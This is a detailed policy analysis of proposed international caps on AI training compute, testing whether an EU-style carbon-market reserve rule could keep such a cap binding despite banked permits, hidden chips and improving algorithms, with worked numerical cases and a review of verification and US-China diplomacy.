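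Several other plans limit training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, combines compute thresholds with a ban on AIs improving other AIs. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* (2023) proposes a procedure to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but does not specify how large each reduction should be.

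*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes two ways to enforce them. Governments can restrict who gets the hardware, through export controls and licences, or regulate how owners configure and use it.

Two proposals resemble the carbon market more closely. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) suggests capping the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in each period. Developers would hold tradable permits and would need fewer if independent evaluators judged their safeguards strong. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a system that would cover only inference. Companies would receive free "AI Allowances", measured in units of electrical power, and could sell or bank them.

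As of late 2026, no government appears to have adopted a compute cap of any of these kinds, and no formal negotiations on one appear to have begun. Laws already use FLOP counts, as Bornstein and Bedi point out, but only for monitoring. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but still allows them to train such models.

### What developers could save for later

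Whether a cap can have a surplus depends on what it limits.

| What the cap limits | Proposal | Can developers keep what they don't use? |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Scher and colleagues, Aguirre | No |
| FLOP per second of inference | Aguirre | No |
| FLOP per period, across all large training runs | Christoph | Only if the rules allow banking |
| Power for inference per year | Bornstein and Bedi | Yes |
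| Chips made per year | Scher and colleagues | They keep the chips, but not the idle time |

A per-run cap can be slack if nobody wants larger runs, but it creates no bank of unused compute to count or withhold. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, a developer who trains five models with 2×10²³ each can't carry over the unused compute, because the next run still can't exceed 10²⁴. The limit also leaves total compute uncapped. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, 100,000 H100s would need just under three hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a data centre of that size could complete about 3,000 runs a year at the limit.

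Developers could use banked permits only as fast as their chips can run, because a chip that stands idle on Monday can't do two days' work on Tuesday. Suppose a regulator issues permits for 8×10²⁶ FLOP a year, and developers use 5×10²⁶ a year for three years. They have then banked 9×10²⁶ and can legally use 17×10²⁶ in the fourth year. If their chips can perform only 10×10²⁶ operations a year, they can't use most of the banked permits that year unless they buy more chips.

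Banking also carries a risk under a compute cap that it doesn't carry in the carbon market. A tonne of CO₂ does much the same damage whether a factory emits it this year or next. But a developer who saves permits for three years could use them all on one very large run, and most of these proposals are meant to prevent large runs. A yearly cap with banking would therefore also need a per-run limit.

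### Quotas above need

Developers have an incentive to exaggerate how much compute they will need, and regulators have to set quotas before they know the actual need. Christoph acknowledges that the EU issued too many allowances at first and that a compute market would also take time to calibrate.

Generous quotas would probably be a shorter-lived problem than they were in Europe, because demand for compute has been growing so fast. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the energy used to train frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020. If demand for compute grew at that rate, a quota of twice current use would become scarce after

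ln 2 ÷ ln 2.4 = 0.79 years,

or less than ten months. This assumes that the boom continues. If investment in AI collapsed, developers would be left with unused permits, as steelmakers were with allowances after 2008.

The allocation method can also create slack. Under Christoph's system, a developer with strong safeguards might need permits for only half the compute it uses. If every developer earned that discount, permits for 10²⁷ FLOP would allow 2×10²⁷ FLOP. Unless the regulator issued fewer permits as ratings improved, the cap would loosen without a vote to raise it.

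In Bornstein and Bedi's system, a company's allowances are

A = O × B × C,

where O is the number of FLOP it uses, B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that the regulator chooses. A company that doubles its computing gets twice as many allowances, so the formula doesn't fix a total at all. It rewards companies for using less power per operation than the benchmark. If the whole industry becomes more efficient faster than the regulator updates the benchmark, every company can have allowances to spare.

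The paper nevertheless contains a proof that the system reduces computing. In its model, a company chooses how many FLOP to use, x, by weighing better performance against a cost of a per FLOP. With a permit price of b per FLOP, the best choice is

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1)),

where k describes how quickly extra compute improves performance. If a and k are both 1, the company uses 1 unit of compute when permits are free and 0.5 units when they cost 3. The proof assumes that b is above zero, but a large surplus could push the price close to zero and remove the reduction. The model also covers a single year and leaves out banking, so it can't show whether a surplus would build up.

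### Chips outside the count

Undeclared chips are a source of slack with no equivalent in the EU's official surplus. A reserve rule based on the number of unused permits would not account for them.

Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. These chips would weaken a cap only if their owners or the Chinese government kept them out of the declared total. Even a small share would matter, as the draft's own estimates of training times show:

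| Undeclared H100s | Days to reach 10²² FLOP | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.2 |

Larger clusters are more useful but easier to find. Satellites can detect sites with more than 10,000 H100s by their buildings, power supply and heat. Below 100 chips, inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and compulsory reporting. Under the draft, governments therefore register the largest clusters on the first day and the smallest within two years. Clusters of 1,000 chips are due to be registered by the tenth day, and a developer who hid one until then would have had almost enough time for a training run at the limit.

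Developers who expect a limit on chip production could stockpile chips before it starts. Unlike banked permits, these chips wear out or become obsolete, typically within a few years.

Declared chips are also a risk. Most would keep running existing models, but a government that left the agreement could switch them to training. The draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and its large clusters must be removed or destroyed first. Scher and colleagues concede that such terms are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

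### Better algorithms

A compute cap loosens as algorithms improve, even if quotas are tight, nobody banks permits and inspectors find every chip. 10²⁴ FLOP will train a more capable model in 2030 than it did in 2020, whereas the warming caused by a tonne of CO₂ stays the same.

Effective compute measures this by multiplying the compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = FLOP × efficiency.

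If efficiency starts at 1 and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches gᵗ after t years. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator has to divide the cap by the same number:

cap after t years = original cap ÷ gᵗ.

The table applies this to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at three rates of progress. The last column gives the effective compute that the original limit would allow after two years if nobody lowered it.

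| Yearly efficiency gain | Cut in the cap each year | Cap after 1 year (FLOP) | Cap after 2 years (FLOP) | Effective compute after 2 years without a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 67% | 3.3×10²⁵ | 1.1×10²⁵ | 9×10²⁶ |
| 6× | 83% | 1.7×10²⁵ | 2.8×10²⁴ | 3.6×10²⁷ |
| 16× | 94% | 6.3×10²⁴ | 3.9×10²³ | 2.6×10²⁸ |

The EU's emissions cap currently falls by 4.3% a year, and legislators have fought over tenths of a percentage point. A compute cap would have to fall by two thirds a year even at the slowest of these three rates.

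A regulator could instead set the limit low initially to leave room for progress. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly for this reason. But if the limit starts ten times lower than it needs to be, progress uses up that margin in 2.1 years at a rate of 3× a year, 1.3 years at 6×, and ten months at 16×.

Progress would also increase the value of banked permits. At 3× a year, a permit for 10²⁵ FLOP would be worth 9×10²⁵ effective FLOP if a developer saved it for two years. Developers could therefore have a strong incentive to wait, and a bank that stayed constant in FLOP would triple in effective FLOP every year.

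The largest cluster that inspectors can ignore would also have to shrink. At 3× a year, the draft's threshold of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year, two after two years and a single chip after two and a half. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. This is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as compute.

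### How fast algorithms improve

The figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of more compute and data. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, or a gain of 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

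Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used a more direct method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how much compute later models needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cited that estimate in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) and guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4× a year. His guess draws on inside knowledge, but he didn't publish the data behind it.

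Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Hernandez and Brown studied images, and Ho and colleagues studied how well models predict text. Neither study fully covers the gains developers now get by training finished models a little further, or by letting a model compute for longer before it replies. An estimate based on how well models perform practical tasks would include these gains and could come out much higher. A cap on training alone would not restrict longer inference.

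Gains from better algorithms also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the work of Ho and colleagues implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and could explain less than a 10-fold gain. Adding innovations from other studies brought the total to under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5× a year. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage over older designs grows with compute. By extrapolating to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

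Individual inventions also make progress uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, equal to about two years of normal progress. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the average rate, because a jump could undermine a cap with little warning.

### Would the cap slow the progress?

A cap could slow progress in algorithms by making large experiments impossible. Developers often test an idea on small models and then check that it still works on large ones, and a per-run limit would prevent that check. The results of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest a slowdown, because if the largest gains appear only at large scale, developers confined to smaller runs should benefit less from new designs. But this evidence covers past inventions, and researchers who could no longer build larger models might look harder for improvements that help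 small ones.

Bornstein and Bedi think scarcity encourages efficiency. Their example is DeepSeek, which built models close to the frontier at a fraction of the usual cost after American export controls cut Chinese developers off from the best chips. Its designs activate only part of the model at a time and compress its working memory. This gives their view some support, but DeepSeek would have had good commercial reasons to cut costs anyway. The same paper reports that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold without facing such a shortage. Export controls also left DeepSeek free to train with as much compute as it could obtain, so the case is little evidence of how developers would respond to a hard limit on each run.

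Restrictions on research could have a larger effect than the cap. The MIRI draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, and would limit monitored training runs to approved techniques. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. They admit that a small group with a new idea and ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

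AI systems might also do the research themselves. The draft allows existing models to keep running. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI development much, but that was before the models of 2026. *A Narrow Path* would ban AIs from improving other AIs, though a commenter on the plan's announcement suspected that the ban would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to work.

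Nobody has observed algorithmic progress under a compute cap, so a regulator who sets the yearly reduction in advance has to guess how the cap will affect that progress. Suppose the regulator expects efficiency to triple each year and so divides a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP by three each year. If efficiency actually grows by 1.5× a year, effective compute falls to a quarter of the intended level after two years. If it grows by 6× a year, effective compute rises to four times the intended level over the same period.

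## Could a reserve rule keep a compute cap binding without renegotiation?

A copy of the EU's rule would stop unused compute permits from piling up without limit, but it would not make a generous cap bind or adjust for better algorithms. Some changes to the rule would help, though the most useful ones depend on figures that rival governments would have to agree on and check.

No published study appears to have applied the EU's formula to a compute cap, so the test below is an original calculation with invented numbers. It can show how the rule behaves, but not what would happen under a real agreement.

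Suppose governments issue 100 compute permits a year, each for the same number of FLOP, and developers can trade and bank them. When the EU's reserve started in 2019, its limits of 833 and 400 million allowances were about 44% and 21% of that year's cap, and its release of 100 million was about 5%. Rounded and scaled to 100 permits, the rule becomes:

| Bank at the end of last year | Change in this year's supply |
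|---|---|
| Above 40 | Withhold 24% of the bank |
| 20 to 40 | None |
| Below 20 | Release 5 from the reserve, if it holds any |

The model leaves out the band in which the EU reserve's intake rises gradually. Its reserve also adjusts supply using the previous day's count, whereas the EU starts adjusting auctions eight months after its count.

### Case 1: the quotas are too generous

Developers use 80 permits a year and would use no more if there were no cap. The bank and the reserve both start empty.

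| Year | Withheld | Supply | Used | Bank at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 85.6 | 80 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 84.3 | 80 | 69.9 |
| 6 | 16.8 | 83.2 | 80 | 73.1 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 82.5 | 80 | 75.5 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 81.9 | 80 | 77.4 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 81.4 | 80 | 78.8 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 81.1 | 80 | 79.9 |
| 20 | 19.9 | 80.1 | 80 | 83.1 |

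Supply falls towards 80, but the bank keeps growing until the rule withholds the whole yearly excess of 20 permits. That happens when

0.24 × bank = 20, which gives a bank of 83.3.

The rule can't shrink the bank any further, because it would withhold less than the excess if the bank were smaller. At the 12% intake rate the Commission has proposed for the EU, the bank would settle at 167.

This is still much better than having no rule, in which case the bank would reach 200 permits after ten years and keep growing. But even with the rule, the cap never makes anyone use less compute, and developers end up holding more than a year's worth of spare permits.

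The rule also does not permanently lower the cap when use is low. If use rose from 80 to 100 permits a year, developers would draw on their banked permits, the rule would withhold fewer permits each year, and supply would return to 100 in the fourth year. Developers would still have 37 permits banked at that point, so the cap would never limit this 25% increase in use.

### Case 2: demand takes off

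After ten years of Case 1, the amount of compute that developers want starts to double every year.

| Year | Permits wanted | Supply | Used | Bank at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 81.1 | 80 | 79.9 |
| 11 | 160 | 80.8 | 160 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 320 | 105 | 105.7 | 0 |
| 13 | 640 | 105 | 105 | 0 |

In year 11 developers use 160 permits under a cap of 100, because the bank covers the difference. The cap starts to bind in year 12, but the empty bank triggers the release of 5 extra permits. By then the reserve holds 139 permits, enough to add 5% to the cap every year for almost 28 years. If the rule also cancelled any permits in the reserve above 20, roughly the EU's threshold of 400 million allowances at this scale, the releases would stop after four years.

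Releasing allowances from the reserve makes sense in the carbon market because prices may rise sharply when firms have no saved allowances left, and legislators want to limit the cost. A compute cap meant for safety, however, should be firmest when developers most want to exceed it.

The earlier intake does help. Without a reserve, developers would have entered year 11 with 200 banked permits and could have used 400 over the next two years, compared with 266 in the table. But a real rule would do worse than this model. If it took 20 months to respond, as the EU's does when measured from mid-year to mid-period, demand that doubles every year would more than triple in that time.

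### Case 3: algorithms improve

Now suppose the quotas are tight from the start. Developers use all 100 permits every year, so the bank is always empty and the reserve has nothing to release. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute rises from 100 in the first year to 2,700 in the fourth.

The trigger doesn't respond to any of this, because it depends only on the number of unused permits. The bank can be empty even if the cap is limiting only the number of operations and not AI capabilities. If the reserve held permits from an earlier slack period, the rule would release them and add another 5% to effective compute.

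Raising the intake rate or lowering the thresholds would make no difference, because the EU's rule corrects for too many permits. Here the number of permits is right, but algorithmic progress has made the compute each one covers capable of producing more powerful AI. If that progress is as fast as most estimates suggest, this failure would soon matter more than the other two.

### Why a bank of compute is more dangerous than a bank of carbon

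A late burst of banked emissions does roughly the same harm as an early one, but banked compute could go into one very large training run. The scaled rule gives a rough idea of how large that run could be.

Suppose ten equal developers each use 8 permits a year in Case 1. At the start of year 11, the bank and the new supply total 161 permits. If one developer bought nearly all of them and could also rent the chips, it could start a run 20 times as large as its usual yearly computing. The reserve limits this risk by keeping the bank near 80 permits, but doesn't remove it.

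Chips can accumulate in the same way. In Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, countries cap their production of compute and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how governments would auction permits to build them, let companies trade the permits freely and share the revenue among citizens. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, presents it as a proposal rather than a prediction, according to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

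Plan A's production cap could bind every year while the stock of chips grows enormously. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a limit of "'only' 4x annual growth" and an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that this stock would be dangerous if the agreement broke down, because governments would have paused software progress just before AI systems could improve themselves rapidly. Those systems would then have far more chips to use for improving themselves.

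The LessWrong review doubts that speed is the main danger. It expects researchers to keep learning how to make AI safe during the pause, so a faster takeoff might begin from a better position. Present evidence can't settle this disagreement, but it matters for designing a rule, because a trigger based on unused permits would detect no surplus in Plan A however many chips there were.

### Using permits to keep them

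Companies in the carbon market save allowances when they foresee scarcity, but developers under a compute cap may use their permits sooner if they foresee withdrawals.

One reason is that a compute cap would have few participants. Suppose two states receive equal shares of the supply and the bank stays above 40. If one state saves 10 permits, the rule withholds 2.4 more from the next year's supply, 1.2 from each state. Over many years, the extra withholding adds up to 10. The state that saved the permits loses 5 permits of future supply, while a company with 1% of the market would lose only 0.1. The other state also loses 5, so a state could even bank permits to reduce its rival's supply.

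Developers could also get around the rule by running worthless computations. A steelmaker has to burn fuel to use up allowances, whereas a developer with idle chips pays only for electricity. In Case 1, developers could let the bank grow to 40, then use 20 permits a year on pointless calculations, and the rule would never withhold any permits. The cap would appear to bind until demand rose sharply, when developers would have the full supply of 100 permits plus the 40 in the bank.

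### Four repairs

Each repair changes what somebody has to measure and who can interfere.

| Repair | Who measures | Who could manipulate the figure | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Nobody needs to | Nobody | Nobody, once it is in the agreement |
| Expiring permits | Inspectors who record compute use | Developers, by running worthless computations | A state that refuses inspections |
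| Cap indexed to efficiency | A technical body that tests algorithms | Developers and governments that hide improvements | Any state that can reject the test results |
| Delegated adjustment | Expert panels | Governments that supply the data | A large enough minority of the voting states |

#### No release

Cancelling withheld permits immediately would keep the cap in Case 2 at 100 instead of 105. This is the easiest fix because it needs no new measurement, but it leaves the other two cases unchanged. It also removes the safety valve. If governments urgently needed more compute, for instance to defend against a cyberattack, they would have to reopen the agreement, and renegotiating under that pressure might raise the cap by more than 5%.

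#### Expiring permits

If every permit expires after a year, nobody can save up permits for a very large run. Permits that last longer would limit saving much less. In Case 1, with two-year permits and no reserve, the bank would grow to 100, which is more than the reserve allows.

Expiry also removes the bank that the rule relies on, so the rule would need to count expired permits instead. Suppose it lowers the next cap, permanently, by 24% of the permits that went unused. Case 1 then looks like this:

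| Year | Cap | Used | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 95.2 | 80 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 91.6 | 80 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 86.7 | 80 | 6.7 |
| 11 | 81.3 | 80 | 1.3 |

The surplus now disappears, because each cut stays in place after the unused permits that caused it are gone. If demand doubled in year 11, developers could use 81 permits instead of 160. This repair works better than the EU's rule in the first two cases.

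It also gives developers the strongest reason to waste compute. If they left 20 permits unused in the first year, they would lose 4.8 permits in every later year. They could avoid that loss by running 20 permits' worth of useless work, paying only for the electricity. Inspectors could rerun a sample of declared work to check that it took place, but this would not show whether anyone needed it.

A temporary slump in use would also lower the cap permanently. If use fell from 100 permits to 40 for one year, the next cap would be 85.6. A government that wants a strict cap might welcome this, but one that hopes to catch up with a rival would not.

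#### A cap indexed to efficiency

Only a cap that falls as algorithms improve deals with Case 3. An index would lower the cap automatically by dividing the 100 permits by measured algorithmic efficiency.

The rule would need a far better measure of algorithmic progress than current research provides. Ho and colleagues estimate past progress at between 1.8× and 5.3× a year. After three years, a cap that started at 100 permits should be 17 at the low rate and 0.7 at the high rate. An index that is wrong by this much could shut down most permitted computing, or let effective compute grow several-fold while the official figures show no change.

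Regulators would also need to agree on what to count. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the technical supplement to Aguirre's proposal, argues that compute controls need a detailed accounting method for both training and inference. Its example traces all the computations that a model's output depends on. Regulators who include different computations could report different totals for the same model.

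Developers would control much of the evidence for the index. If a company discovers a threefold improvement and publishes it, the cap falls for everyone, including that company. If it keeps the discovery secret, the cap stays the same and the company alone gets three times as much out of each permit. Governments would have the same motive to keep the discoveries of their leading domestic companies secret.

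One answer, proposed in Plan A, is to make companies share their algorithms. According to the LessWrong review, this is mainly meant to stop companies from racing for a secret advantage, but it would also let a technical body see what to test. The review raises concerns about whether governments could suppress covert projects.

An indexed cap would eventually fall below the level that inspectors can enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and finds that detecting hidden facilities is the part most likely to fail as limits tighten. Facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but detection gets much harder below that size.

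Combining this with the training times in the MIRI draft gives a rough date. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 8.5×10²⁵ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per run that fell threefold every year would reach that level in

ln(10²⁷ ÷ 8.5×10²⁵) ÷ ln 3 = 2.2 years.

If efficiency improved by only 1.5× a year, it would take about six years. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is already far below this level. Indexing thus keeps the cap binding for developers who comply but makes it easier for others to cheat.

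#### Delegated adjustment

Governments could also agree in advance to let a vote change the numbers. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, does this in Article 2(9). The procedure has five steps:

1. Expert panels assess the science and the available alternatives.
2. The treaty's secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the parties meet.
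3. The parties try to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.
5. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes this clause.

The main difference between an adjustment and an amendment is that national parliaments don't have to ratify an adjustment. The parties need an amendment to control a new chemical, and it binds only the countries that ratify it.

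The procedure has produced cuts. The parties adopted *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 29 June 1990, and it entered into force just over eight months later, on 7 March 1991. The next round, adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992, also bound all the parties, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Some changes were very small. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered one figure in the limit on HCFCs, a group of replacement chemicals, from 3.1 to 2.8.

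With this procedure, people could adjust a compute cap in response to changes nobody put into a formula. An expert panel could recommend a cut because of a new algorithm, a hidden stock of chips or a jump in capabilities. However, the procedure would be slow. Six months' notice and six months' delay add up to a year, in which effective compute would triple at the rate in Case 3. The parties could shorten the second six months. They could also vote for several years of cuts at once, but then they would again be guessing the rate of progress.

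The voting rule would be harder to agree on. In the Montreal Protocol, the two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An amendment text from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this consumption requirement with separate majorities among developing countries that qualify for special treatment and among all other parties.

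Neither version suits a compute agreement well. In an agreement between only the United States and China, a two-thirds majority means both of them, so each keeps its veto. A vote weighted by compute would favour the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI in which owners in China hold 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If China's real share is anywhere near that, it could not block a proposal alone. One vote per country would let states with hardly any AI industry outvote the two that have most of it.

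Money might persuade smaller countries to support strict limits. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund helps developing countries comply, and Christoph similarly suggests spending permit auction revenue on AI infrastructure and auditing capacity in emerging economies. This could win votes, but it would not make the United States or China accept a result they had voted against.

A more modest change would be to reverse the default. In the MIRI draft, the technical body's emergency cuts lapse unless both governments approve them. If the cuts instead stayed in force unless both governments voted to undo them, neither could restore the looser limit alone. A similar default is much of the reason the EU's reserve has lasted. With this change, the two governments would fight over who sits on the technical body, and each might still prefer to keep its veto over the cuts.

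### What the EU has that rival states lack

The EU's rule works without a yearly vote partly because everyone accepts the count of allowances in circulation. The European Commission takes emissions data from the Union Registry on one day in April and ignores anything companies report later. The count also includes data from a Swiss register for some airlines. The rule already reaches beyond the EU, since Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also withhold allowances, as does the United Kingdom for power stations in Northern Ireland. But all these countries have agreed to apply the relevant EU rules.

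An EU government that dislikes the formula's result has few options. Poland took its objections to the EU's Court of Justice, lost, and kept applying the rule. Legislators have rewritten the formula several times, but only by passing laws, and the old formula stayed in force until each new one took effect. The United States and China share no court that could rule on an objection and no legislature that could change the formula. If one of them rejected a count, the other could only argue, retaliate or leave the agreement.

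#### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task of verifying a compute agreement into tracking new chips, controlling chips in declared facilities and finding chips held elsewhere. Tracking new chips is probably the easiest of these. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or governments could halt production if tracking failed.

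Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to a company, but it has located the facilities for only 15% of them. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to identify most of the remaining owners but leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips would be about 5% of the total, the same as the yearly release in the scaled rule, and could be enough for a very large secret project.

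Cooling equipment explains why smaller sites are so hard to find:

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Cooling equipment | What it looks like from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | Ordinary outdoor condensers | Fits in a 12-metre container |

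In test data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, about the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller sites. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide a site could conceal a much larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but can't be ruled out with full confidence.

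Consumer chips could become another gap, because Plan A leaves them outside its cap at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan suggests extending the permit system to these chips, or redesigning them so that they can't train AI, if production heads towards twice its current level. This works somewhat like a trigger, but it changes what the cap covers, and governments would still have to decide when the condition was met.

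#### Checking how developers use them

The EU only needs to know how much each company emitted, but enforcing a compute rule might require knowing what a chip was doing, and the technology for monitoring that is still at an early stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic and repeats some of the calculations to check them, using a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A fully verifiable data centre has yet to be built. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a consortium of government and industry build one.

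Checking that a chip is switched off is much easier. In the declared facilities that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors could confirm that the chips were present and powered down. A reserve for compute could therefore withhold chips instead of permits. If the rule required a 20% cut, each side would shut down a fifth of its declared chips and let the other's inspectors watch. Neither would have to reveal its algorithms or its customers' data. This would work only for the chips that inspectors know about, and it would not offset better algorithms unless the rule also required further cuts as algorithms improved.

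Technical feasibility is only part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers some forms of verification workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. Investing in verification now could reduce costs and security concerns later.

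#### What governments might accept

An automatic rule needs an agreed starting point, and even that looks difficult. The LessWrong review describes Plan A's caps as the hardest part to negotiate, because the possible ways to divide the total, such as by population or current holdings, each favour one side. A critical essay, *AI 2040*, objects that the scenario leaves bans on unsafe training to whatever most nations support, "weighted by bargaining clout". A reserve rule would not be automatic if applying it depended on bargaining power each time.

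States outside the agreement would limit what its members could accept. Bornstein and Bedi would give permits away because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay for them, which they call "AI leakage". They also reject a general cap on development as harsh and unrealistic. Free permits might keep companies from leaving, but they would not reassure a government that fears losing its lead to a country with no cap.

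Current diplomacy is a long way from a compute cap with a reserve rule. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

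In September, 22 leaders signed a declaration asking the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting, where states would still have to negotiate a response.

The closest thing to a shared trigger is the channel for reporting AI incidents that the US and China agreed to set up in September. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree which ones to pass on. Even a rule that only requires one government to notify the other therefore needs a measurement and a threshold, and by late November neither government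 had published one.
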